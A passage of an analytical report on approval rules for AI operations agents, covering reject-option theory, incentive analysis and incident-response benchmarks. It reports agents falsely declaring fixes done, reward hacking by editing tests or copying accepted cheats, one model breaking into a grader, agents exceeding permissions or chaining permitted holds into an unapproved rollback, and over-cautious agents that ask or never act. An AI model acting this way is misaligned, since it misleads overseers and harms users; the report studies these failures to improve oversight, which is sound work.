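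Designers of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, faced a similar choice decades ago. A program that reads handwritten postcodes can guess at a smudged digit or pass the envelope to a clerk. Chow described the best rule for this "reject option" in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case on carries a smaller penalty r, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − r.

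*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where r is 0.2. The program answers when it is more than 80% sure, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Similarly, an operations agent with a threshold of 0.15 can often manage with a crude estimate of p.

The rule for holding differs from Chow's because the shop loses more with every minute it waits, whereas the loss from passing an envelope to the clerk is fixed. A hold can also do damage, while Chow's program does nothing until the clerk decides. The split policy applies an extreme version of the reject option to repairs, since the agent must pass every repair to a human, however sure it is. It lets the agent choose its own threshold for holds.

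Language models seem to differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without asking a human. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then either act on each prediction or refer it to a human. The models received a hint about how accurate each prediction was likely to be. The accuracy at which a model switched from mostly asking to mostly acting ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would mostly ask even when certain to be right. Two models from the same family differed by 38 percentage points.

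Without the hint, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations tested. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, Chow's rule sets the threshold for acting without asking at 75% confidence. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini about this ratio and gave it more room to reason, the share of its decisions that followed the rule rose from 65% to 87%.

The tasks did not involve computer incidents, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures probably don't carry over. But a company that replaces its agent's model should check how often the new one holds, even if its written policy stays the same.

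*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when a program's probability estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. A company could similarly set a higher threshold for drains than for freezes.

### Costs beyond the wait

The formula for holding first includes only what happens in the T minutes before a human decides, so it badly understates the case for holding first when a fault is spreading. In the earlier example of the spreading checkout fault, only 90 of the 850 extra failed orders came during the ten-minute wait for approval. The formula would leave out the other 760.

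It also assumes that a useless hold stays in place until the human decides. An agent that watches the error rate could lift the hold sooner. If the agent can tell after three minutes that a drain isn't helping, and can lift it then without doing damage, the threshold with a 15-minute wait and a q of 0.1% drops from 0.15 to 0.05.

The formula counts the risk of a larger failure only against holding first, which assumes that the engineer would refuse every drain that would go wrong. If the engineer instead approves everything, the same drain goes ahead T minutes later with much the same risk, so the q·L term drops out and the threshold is 0.125 in every row of the table of worked figures. If the engineer would catch half of the dangerous drains, the threshold for a q of 5% and a 15-minute wait falls from 1.17 to 0.65.

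*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for when a junior AI agent should pass work to a senior decision-maker. The agent should ask more readily when the senior is more reliable, when mistakes do more harm and when asking is less of a burden. To set a sensible threshold for asking, a company therefore needs to know how often its engineers would refuse a dangerous request.

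## Incentive analysis: why an agent might hold too often

The formula for holding first helps only if the agent weighs the company's costs, and its training may have taught it to weigh something else. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and companies tend to deploy whichever agent does best on their tests. If the score leaves out a cost, such as that of keeping a drained cell empty for hours, nothing in training discourages the agent from increasing it.

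The split policy adds to this problem by making a hold more attractive relative to a repair, because the agent has to wait for approval only when it wants to repair the system.

### A free hold and a costly repair

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for repairing a fault and 6 for a hold that clears the alert (all figures here are invented). Asking for approval lowers its expected score by 5 points, because the score falls while the agent waits and the human may refuse.

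| Rule | Points for repairing | Points for holding | Better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval for either | 10 | 6 | Repair |
| Approval for both | 5 | 1 | Repair |
| Split policy | 5 | 6 | Hold |
| Split policy, plus a charge of 0.5 points an hour for an expected four hours of open hold | 5 | 4 | Repair |

Training on such a score would make the agent hold more often, even if it never reasoned about points.

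The repair scores 4 points higher than the hold, both when neither action needs approval and when both do. The hold scores higher only when the repair alone needs approval and that requirement lowers the repair's score by more than 4 points.

Once a hold has earned the agent 6 points, the repair adds only 4 more and approval still subtracts 5, so the agent loses a point if it then asks for the repair, as a defender of the policy would say it should. The hourly charge helps here too, because a prompt repair would save up to 2 points of it, making the repair worth up to 6. The problem also shrinks if waiting subtracts fewer points once the hold has stopped the harm. Nobody seems to have published real values for any of these quantities.

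Some evidence from programming suggests that how easily agents can ask for help affects what they do. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), Gomez gave eight models nine problems with faulty tests that could reject correct answers. In 23.6% of runs, models engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, for example by editing the test. The rate fell to 15.0% when Gomez added a tool for reporting the faulty test, and to 5.3% when he combined the tool with a written ban on cheating. The ban alone lowered it to 9.7%, so easy reporting was only part of the effect. Reporting a fault with one tool call is also much easier than waiting for an engineer to wake up and approve a repair.

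### Scores that stop at the alert

Measuring agents by time to mitigate similarly favours holds, because a drain gets the same score whether the repair follows an hour or a week later. AI Operator's loop has the same weakness because it ends once the alert clears.

On some tests, an agent could score well without repairing anything. ITBench, a benchmark for operations agents, counts a fault as mitigated when its alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple loop that keeps restarting pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems without fixing the underlying defects. This result isn't evidence that any agent has deliberately exploited the weakness.

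In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on broken applications in a total of 3,000 runs, and kept traffic flowing after each agent said it had finished. In 756 of the 1,948 failed runs, the service was still outside its normal limits when the agent declared the job done. In 782 failed runs, some of them the same ones, the agent's change did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Giving the models more time to reason barely helped, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the models "still declare once the alarm is quiet".

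Most of this looks like overconfidence. In a side experiment, a program put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test happened to pass before the fault returned.

Agents seem to deliberately substitute a temporary recovery for a lasting repair much less often. Fu and colleagues had four AI judges look for this and other strategies aimed at passing the checks, and each judge flagged between 0% and 3.2% of runs. In the clearest case of gaming, Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading program instead of completing the task. This happened in an earlier version of the tasks, which lacked information the agent needed to submit its work.

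Incident-Arena's checks also reject the cruder shortcuts of emptying a queue of waiting work and switching off traffic, but its failure counts don't show how often agents tried them. There seem to be no published counts of operations agents silencing alerts or scaling services to zero to pass a check, so the concern that they would do so still rests only on argument.

### Repairs built from permitted holds

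An agent can also avoid the approval requirement by describing a repair as a hold, or by combining steps that need no approval into a repair. Suppose the shop's agent decides that version 42 is faulty. It pins version 41 for all new machines and drains the machines running 42. The shop's automation then deletes the idle machines and starts new ones, which load version 41. The agent has made two permitted holds, but together they have caused a rollback that nobody approved. If version 42 had changed the format of customer records, version 41 might be unable to read them.

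No published case seems to show an operations agent doing this, but agents do exceed their permissions. In 448 of the failed runs in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Most of these changes probably resulted from misdiagnosis, since more than half affected a part of the system that didn't contain the fault. Fu and colleagues also cite work by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with vague operations instructions overstepped a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. An agent that misreads its permissions would also cross the line between holds and repairs, even without scheming.

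### Blame for doing nothing

After an outage, a company's reviewers will ask why the agent didn't act. A needless hold rarely gets the same attention. The customers it turned away leave few traces, and it is hard to prove that there would have been no outage without the hold. If the reviews affect the agent's score, missed faults will lower the score more than needless holds do, perhaps by far more than the difference in actual harm justifies.

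Suppose the agent loses 20 points for a missed fault and 1 point for a needless hold. It maximizes its score by holding whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If a needless hold really does 5 points of damage, the right threshold is 20%. The agent would then hold whenever the chance of a fault was between 5% and 20%, and the company would be better off without those holds.

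The support for this route is also mostly argument, but the tests developers use do have the bias it depends on. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, including their own. Only one fully grades cases where the right response is to change nothing, and its agents read recorded data, so they couldn't hold a system. An agent trained on the others would get little practice at leaving a healthy system alone.

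### Agents that copy one another

An agent that reads old incident records may find that another agent drained a cell and closed the incident. It may then do the same, much as Microsoft's agent proposed a restart partly because one had worked in January.

The best evidence on copying comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7% of agents broke the rule. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

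Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Telling an operations agent that an incident closes when the alert clears might have a similar effect.

Rejecting a cheat afterwards gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate after three rounds to 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

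Vaid did not study holding moves, and they could spread more or less easily than cheats. The split policy permits holds, so an agent that copies a needless one breaks no rule. But an operations agent usually has an honest way to succeed, which the agents in these experiments lacked. The tendency to cheat also weakened in some settings. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen a cheat accepted, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, against 32% for the comparison group. Results also varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

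### How open holds accumulate

Even if most holds are sensible, they can pile up. If agents make six new holds a day and each stays open for an average of two days until someone repairs the fault, about twelve will be open at any time, which may be manageable. But if people can clear only five a day, the backlog grows by one a day. Starting from twelve, it reaches 42 after 30 days, and a new hold then takes more than eight days to clear.

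Open holds also use up the spare capacity that made them safe. Suppose one in six holds drains one of the shop's ten cells, a different cell each time. With twelve holds open, two cells are out of service, which already overloads the other eight at a regional peak. After six days of growth, eighteen holds are open and three cells are drained, so the remaining seven run at 100% even in normal hours.

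The backlog also gives the agent more reason to hold. Engineers who are busy clearing old holds take longer to approve new repairs, so the agent has to wait longer when it asks for one.

There is indirect evidence that agents leave temporary changes behind. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% on whether the result lasted, but only 38.9% on cleaning up. All 18 combinations left something behind. The tasks didn't test holding moves, and a leftover file does less harm than a forgotten drain, but lifting a hold is also a cleanup task.

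GitLab's *An impatient SRE's guide to deleting alerts* tells engineers who silence an alert for a known problem to point to the issue tracking the fix. A company could similarly require its agent to name a repair and an owner for every hold. This would make forgotten holds easier to find, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to clear them.

### Remedies and how they fail

**Automatic expiry** keeps a forgotten hold from lasting forever, but it can also release a hold while the fault persists. If the freeze on the shop's release expired at 14:42 and the repair arrived at 15:00, the faulty version would start spreading again at 14:42. Checking the system's health first doesn't always help, because a drained cell with no customers produces no errors. It's safer to let a little traffic back in as a test, or to page an engineer at expiry and leave the hold in place. Paging adds to the work of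 people who are already behind.

**A budget of open holds** directly limits how many holds can be open at once. But with six new holds a day and two-day repairs, a budget of ten would be full on an ordinary day, leaving no room for holds during a large outage. Counting holds also encourages bigger ones, since draining a whole region counts the same as draining one cell. A company could instead limit the total capacity that holds remove, and require approval for holds beyond that limit rather than forbid them.

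**A charge for time held** addresses the price difference most directly, but it's hard to set well. At 0.5 points an hour, a hold that stays open for two days loses the agent 24 points, four times what the hold earns. An agent facing that charge would stop making useful holds because the engineers are slow. The charge could stop once the agent proposes a repair, but then a hasty, useless proposal would stop it too. It's also unclear how the charge would affect a deployed agent, since its model may no longer be learning. The company could state the charge in the agent's instructions, although GPT-5-mini didn't always follow Chow's rule even when told the relative costs.

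**Scoring on restored service** removes the reward for merely quieting an alert. SREGym checks the live system, and Incident-Arena also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. In the side experiment with the recurring fault, Incident-Arena's checks rejected all 11 false reports of success. But a company can't casually trigger a fault again while customers are using the service, and Incident-Arena's three minutes of further traffic would miss a memory leak that takes hours to return. If only the final state counts, the agent gets no credit for protecting users while it waits for approval, so the score would have to give some credit for a useful hold and more for a lasting repair.

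**Reviewing samples** can catch problems that the score misses. Google already selects a varied sample of incidents for human experts to check. But if 1% of holds are deliberate attempts to game the score, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Reviewers may also disagree. In Incident-Arena, one AI judge flagged 15% of runs as at least suspicious and another flagged 68%. Vaid's results suggest that reviewers should remove bad holds from the records that other agents read, because marking them as rejected may not stop agents from copying them.

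Scoring the agent on restored service, with some credit for useful holds, looks like the best place to start, because it corrects the incentive instead of limiting the damage. An expiry that pages a human would be a sensible addition for drains and pins. Faster approval would also help. In the example, it would only have to reduce the points lost by asking to below 4.

### The case that agents hold too little

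Some agents are reluctant to act, although the analysis so far assumes they are eager to. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of live applications and injected about sixty overlapping faults over an hour. As the faults piled up, the agents wrote many more reports but took few extra actions. One went from about 13 reports per turn to 152 and never acted. Another took five actions in three runs. The benchmark didn't make them wait for human approval, so the burden of asking for it can't explain their reluctance.

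Other agents in the same benchmark had the opposite problem. Two of them took almost 70 actions each, nearly half on services with no active fault. Tian and colleagues don't separate holds from repairs, and they tested cheaper models rather than the strongest ones, so we can't infer much from either pattern about how a leading model would behave under the split policy.

A high rate of false holds wouldn't prove overuse either. An agent acting exactly at the 15% threshold from the earlier worked example would make five to six useless drains for every useful one, and the company would be no worse off than if it had waited. The right test is whether the agent holds below the threshold and how often it fails to hold above it.

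To measure that, a company would need a record of every alert, including those on which the agent did nothing. The record would have to show whether the fault was real, whether a hold helped or would have helped, and how long any hold lasted. Google's records of AI Operator might supply some of this, but the comparison would be biased because Google requires approval mainly for the riskier cases.

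A direct experiment would be better. Researchers could use SREGym or a similar test system to give the same agent the same faults under three rules: no approval, approval for everything, and the split policy. They would also need to include some false alarms. If letting agents hold without approval makes them hold too often, the agent should leave more faults on hold without asking for a repair under the split policy than under either of the other rules. If agents hold too little, many faults that a quick hold would have contained should continue to harm users under all three rules.

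## Benchmark experiments: how well agents choose, limit and undo their actions

Researchers have tested several abilities that the split policy relies on, such as choosing an action that helps and undoing one that doesn't, but nobody seems to have compared the policy itself with other approval rules in a controlled experiment. In most of these tests, researchers run a demonstration application, such as a mock online shop, on Kubernetes, send it artificial traffic and break something on purpose. The agent gets tools for reading logs and changing the system, and software then checks whether the service has recovered.

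### Undoing a failed attempt

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an operations agent that acts without human approval and reverses its own mistakes. Its safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, is that no attempt may leave the system in a worse state than before. The agent measures how bad a state is by adding up three weighted counts: active alerts, broken promises to customers about service quality, and unhealthy machines. A total crash counts as infinitely bad. An attempt goes as follows:

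1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again, and keeps the changes if the figure is no higher than before.
4. If the figure is higher, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.
5. If the failure persists, the agent tries another plan, up to nine more times.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, draining a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 while programs move elsewhere, then lowers it to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

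The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that nothing else changes the system during an attempt. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but in a real company, engineers, deployment tools and perhaps other agents also change the system. The second is that undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse, and moves files to backup storage instead of deleting them. This works well for Kubernetes settings, but undoing an attempt can't recall an email or stop a retry storm it set off.

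The rule also doesn't count harm done during an attempt. If an attempt doubles the shop's failed orders from 30 to 60 a minute for five minutes, 150 more orders fail, even if the undo is perfect. A hold that clears enough alerts also passes the check, no matter how long it then stays open.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of staged faults. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), while the best competing agent solved 6 (46.2%). It also solved 9 of ITBench's 18 problems (50.0%), while that benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. Chen and colleagues base their claim that STRATUS succeeds at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on these results. The ITBench result is weak evidence, because eight of the nine successes came from restarting pods, the shortcut described earlier.

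On the 13 AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS solved 2 with one attempt per problem, 3 when it could retry but not undo its actions, and 9 when it could do both. The sample is small, but the results suggest that failed attempts often leave a system harder to fix.

The split policy is based on holds being easy to undo and repairs being risky, but STRATUS applies the same undo procedure to both. If a company can reliably reverse a configuration change, it has less reason to make the agent wait for approval. But the first plan usually failed, so customers would be affected by several wrong attempts.

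### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

SREGym is a larger test, with 90 problems ranging from wrong network ports to failing disks. Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model three times on each problem, with and without noise. The noise was brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. An AI judge graded the diagnoses against a nine-question checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100.

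| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful mitigation, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% |

Noise made every combination worse at diagnosis, but it substantially reduced mitigation only for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6. Noise might confuse an agent that compares the system before and after each attempt, since an unrelated alert can make a good change look harmful. This is only a guess, because STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 showed no such drop.

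These results seem to support acting before the cause is known. Mitigation still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases when the initial diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 68% to 89% when it was right. Some of that gap probably arises because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

SREGym counts a mitigation as successful only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so most of its "mitigation" is repair under the split policy. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. Others tried one action, saw that the failure persisted and revised their approach. In runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. Under the split policy, each extra attempt that was a repair would need human approval.

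A hold needs less information than a repair, but the agent must still know where to apply it. In one SREGym problem, a machine's disk intermittently returned errors. Moving work off that machine would have been a sensible hold, even for an agent that knew nothing about disks. But in every run that Clark and colleagues describe, the agent blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. An agent with that diagnosis would probably have frozen releases or restarted the application, and the errors would have continued.

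The agents also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes noise. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit that anomaly. Under the split policy, such an agent could drain a healthy machine without asking for approval. SREGym wouldn't necessarily penalise this, because it checks the final state and doesn't count needless actions.

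A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sensible action. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop and tested how well several methods identified the cause and chose a recovery action. The strongest language models identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but chose a valid action in only 36.8% to 60.3%. A typical mistake was to restart a service that couldn't look up another service's address, when the lookup itself needed repair. These results support requiring approval for repairs, but an engineer who checks only the diagnosis will approve many repairs that don't work.

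### Actions outside the incident

SREGym's final check says little about how carefully an agent acts. In SRE-Marathon, the test with about sixty overlapping faults, Tian and colleagues measure this with a figure they call intervention risk:

intervention risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

An action is out of scope if it affects a service beyond the reach of the incident the agent named. Forbidden operations include reading passwords and deleting the test environment. If an agent executes ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation, its intervention risk is 3/11, or 27.3%.

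Tian and colleagues also counted requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, and expressed the total as a percentage of the total in a run where no agent acted. A figure above 100% means customers were worse off with the agent. The results below are averages over three applications.

| Method | Intervention risk | Degraded requests, relative to no action |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 100.8% |
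| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| Runbook, no language model | 2.8% | 111.0% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 80.7% |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | No actions | 92.8% |

ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. RAG retrieves recent logs and measurements and writes one plan per turn, while Runbook follows a fixed table that matches each alert to an action. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, so the risk figures reflect only out-of-scope actions.

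Intervention risk seems to be a poor guide to harm. RAG almost always stayed within scope, yet customers had about 50% more degraded requests than with no agent. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 had one of the highest risk figures, but fewer requests degraded than with no agent. Of its 46 actions, 44 were on services that had an active fault, so some of its "out-of-scope" actions were probably filed under the wrong incident.

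Both measures are also noisy. ORBIT never changed anything, so its degradation figure should have been 100%, but it was 92.8%. ReAct's risk on one application ranged from 13.6% to 59.3% across three fault schedules. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though RAG's 150.5% is harder to attribute to noise.

In SRE-Marathon's main test, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the test removed it, and several were usually active at once. In shorter runs where faults stayed until the end, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of them when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten. A quick hold would be most useful in runs with many faults at once, where repairs rarely arrive in time. The benchmark gave agents tools to restart, roll back, scale and reconfigure services, but none designed to freeze releases, shed traffic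 or drain a zone.

### Scoring the risk before acting

SRE-Marathon measures scope after the agent has acted. Dai and colleagues try to predict an action's risk beforehand, using three scores from 0 to 1. Blast radius is the predicted chance that a service's health changes within a minute of the action, averaged across all services. Reversibility is the predicted chance that a rollback will succeed within a set time. Uncertainty is how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

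Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of fixing a problem, but in Dai and colleagues' example, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. Their system sets a limit for each score and rejects any action that violates one, so a high chance of success can't make up for an action being hard to undo.

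In one case, a network fault cut off a payment service. The system rejected the highest-ranked action, restarting the service, as too hard to reverse. It then drained the service's connections without asking for approval, which the split policy would also have allowed. Dai and colleagues counted the incident as resolved after 52 seconds, but their criterion is that measurements recover within 60 seconds, which doesn't show that anyone repaired the network.

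The scores also depend on how their designers define "reversible". The connection drain in this case had an implied reversibility of 0.88, whereas Cai and colleagues' stricter scale gave a site drain 0.20. Draining connections is gentler than draining a whole site, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the score includes lasting side effects. A company that copied a reversibility limit from one scoring system to another could approve actions it meant to stop.

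Dai and colleagues tested their system on a 41-service train-booking application with 11 kinds of fault and 12 possible actions. False remediation, meaning an action that failed or made things worse, occurred in 11.2% of cases with their system, 18.3% with a runbook and 21.4% with a language model that had no risk check. Their system escalated 36.5% of decisions to a human, and the other two escalated none.

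Much of the improvement seems to come from asking instead of acting. If the 11.2% false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, as Dai and colleagues' definition implies, the system executed at most 63.5% of them, and at least 17.6% of those actions failed, which is barely better than the runbook. Combining the three scores into one raised false remediation to 15.2%, but that version also asked much less often, and its failure rate per executed action was about the same.

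When every method escalated about 34% of decisions, the system had the lowest false-remediation rate, at 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. It also performed fairly well with bad diagnoses. Its rate rose to 15.1% when Dai and colleagues replaced 30% of the diagnoses with random ones.

These results come from simulated operators. Dai and colleagues trained the system on the decisions of a program that usually chose suitable actions but acted at random a quarter of the time. Real engineers' mistakes are less random, and they may all misread an incident in the same way. The system also asks engineers less often when they are busy, on 27.8% of decisions at half load and 2.8% at 80% load. This interrupts them less, but it gives the agent the most freedom when many things are failing. Google's Actus does nearly the reverse, requiring approval when production looks abnormal.

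The closest published test of a permission split is *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent can only read the system and another can change it using commands from an approved list. Together they solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks at least once in five tries, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. This suggests that restricting permissions needn't make an agent less capable, although most of those tasks involve diagnosis, and an agent can't start over five times in a live incident. *AOI* also separated only reading from writing, so a drain and a configuration repair both counted as writes.

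### What stronger models change

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. STRATUS's original results come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and SRE-Marathon deliberately used cheaper models. Newer models do better on the older problems. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83.3% of the 34 problems that SREGym took from AIOpsLab and ITBench.

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, provides the most recent evidence and tests models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fu and colleagues report that the best configuration passed 64.3% of runs on 20 new tasks. The agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to reach the first correct action. In the shop, many engineers would take longer than that to acknowledge the page.

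The agents were much worse at stopping. In 1,638 runs, they carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those runs passed. Some failed because the agent finished before a backlog had cleared, and others because it made a correct repair and then spoiled it, for example by raising a database's connection limit too far. The pass rate was 69.6% when the agent changed nothing after the full repair and 53.0% when it made further changes. Transactional No-Regression might not catch such mistakes, because a setting can be unsafe long before it triggers an alert.

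Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but the result suggests that at least some human experts could usefully review an agent's repairs.

### How the tests score a hold

None of these studies reports results for holding actions separately from results for repairs. Depending on the test, a holding action that protects customers but leaves the fault in place may count as a full success or a complete failure.

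| Study | What counts as success | Likely score for a useful hold without a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, on ITBench | The alert clears | Success |
| Dai and colleagues | Measurements recover within 60 seconds | Success |
| Tian and colleagues | The symptom disappears and stays away | Often success, as a "repair" |
| Clark and colleagues | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Failure |
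| Qi and colleagues | The action is on a list of valid recovery plans | Probably failure |
| Fu and colleagues | The service stays healthy and the repair lasts | Usually failure |

An agent may therefore score high on the first three tests while leaving many faults unrepaired, or score low on the others despite making useful holds. Neither kind of score shows whether a company should adopt the split policy.

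### A direct test of the split policy

Researchers could use SREGym for the three-rule comparison proposed earlier, because it lets them add new faults, noise and tools. They would need to add tools for freezing, shedding, pinning and draining, and run the application in several zones with limited spare capacity, so that a careless drain could do damage. As in SRE-Marathon, they should test each rule on the same schedule of faults. The schedule should include cases in which holding is the wrong response.

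| Case | Best response |
|---|---|
| A bad release has reached only one zone | Freeze the release or drain the zone, then ask for a repair |
| A corrupt record breaks orders in every zone | Ask for a repair at once, since draining a zone won't help |
| A machine fails while the other zones are nearly full | Shed a little traffic, since a drain would overload them |
| A pod crashes and recovers by itself | Do nothing |

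The comparison would be more useful with a fourth rule, based on Bilal and colleagues' proposal to divide mitigations into low-risk ones, with well-tested ways to undo them, and high-risk ones, such as permanent configuration edits. Under this rule, an agent could make a well-tested rollback without asking but would need approval for a dangerous drain. If this rule protected customers better than the split policy, companies would have little reason to base permission on an action's purpose.

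At first, the approver could be a program that answers after 3 or 15 minutes and refuses half of the harmful requests. Researchers could then vary the delay and the refusal rate, which both affect the threshold for holding first. Later experiments would need real engineers, since a program doesn't get tired or learn to trust the agent.

Software could separate holds from repairs by checking what each action did. An action is a hold if customers suffer less but the planted fault remains, and a repair if the fault is gone, even if the agent called it a hold. Comparing the agent's labels with these results would show how often it made repairs without the required approval.

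The main measure should be the total number of failed or slow requests, including those during the wait for approval. Researchers should also report false holds, missed opportunities to hold, the capacity that holds removed, and how long each hold stayed in place after it stopped being useful. SREGym's 30-minute limit is too short for that last measure, so some runs would need to last many hours.

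By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false holds from 10% to 15% of runs would require about 680 independent runs per rule, or about 2,700 for four rules. GPT-6 Astra's model costs averaged $3.28 a run in Incident-Arena. At that price, the experiment would cost roughly $9,000, plus computing and the added cost of the longer runs, which is cheap compared with one serious outage.

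Even this experiment couldn't measure the risk of the rarest failures. If one drain in a thousand sets off a cascading failure, 680 runs with one drain each would produce no such failure about half the time. Estimating that risk requires records from systems that have made many thousands of holds on real traffic.

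## Deployed systems: machines that isolate faults and people who repair them

For at least a decade, large data centres have let software isolate some faults without human approval. By 2016, one major cloud provider had a program that automatically switched off faulty network links and opened a ticket for a technician to repair each one. Among systems with published results, this is the closest to letting AI agents hold a failing system without approval while humans approve repairs, although the program followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

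### Switching off faulty links

In a data centre, a switch at the top of each rack of servers connects them to the rest of the network, mostly through optical cables. Dirt on a connector or a sharp bend in a fibre can corrupt packets of data, which the receiver then discards. *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks* (Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2017) studied 350,000 links over seven months and found that this corruption caused about as many lost packets as congestion did. Sending less traffic relieves congestion but doesn't fix a dirty connector, so somebody has to take the link out of use and repair it.

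When a link lost more than a set share of packets, such as one in a million, the provider's software switched it off, as long as the switch kept enough other links. This is a very small drain, because traffic moves to other links while the fault remains. Technicians took two days on average to resolve a ticket. Zhuo and colleagues estimate that corruption would have destroyed about a hundred times as many packets without the software.

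The software had an easier job than most operations agents. Each link has its own error counter, and a link's corruption rate is fairly stable and mostly unrelated to how busy the link is, so the evidence usually showed which link to switch off. The software also couldn't clean a fibre, so it never had to choose between holding and asking permission to repair. Technicians controlled the repairs because nobody else could do them, so the system provides little evidence about how well an approval gate works.

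### Counting paths before acting

Switching off too many links would replace corruption with congestion. The provider's software guarded against this by checking one switch at a time, but this method could fail badly.

Suppose a rack's switch has five uplinks, each leading to a middle switch with five uplinks of its own. The rack then has 25 paths to the top of the network, and the company wants it to keep at least 60% of them, or 15. If the software applies the 60% limit to each switch separately, it allows every switch to lose two uplinks. If they all do, the rack's switch keeps three, and the three middle switches it can still reach keep three each. Every switch passes the check, but the rack has only nine paths left, or 36%.

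The company could raise the limit for each switch to 77%, the square root of 60%. That protects the rack, but each switch can then lose only one uplink. In this example from Zhuo and colleagues, the software would switch off 4 of the 16 corrupting links, although it could safely switch off 12.

Their system, CorrOpt, counts paths through the whole network instead:

1. Each switch just below the top layer counts its working links to that layer.
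2. Each switch one layer down adds up the counts of the switches it can still reach. This continues down to the racks, so every rack has a total.
3. When a link starts corrupting packets, CorrOpt recalculates the totals for the racks below it as if the link were off.
4. If all those racks would keep their required share, CorrOpt switches off the link and opens a ticket with a suggested repair. Otherwise the link stays on.
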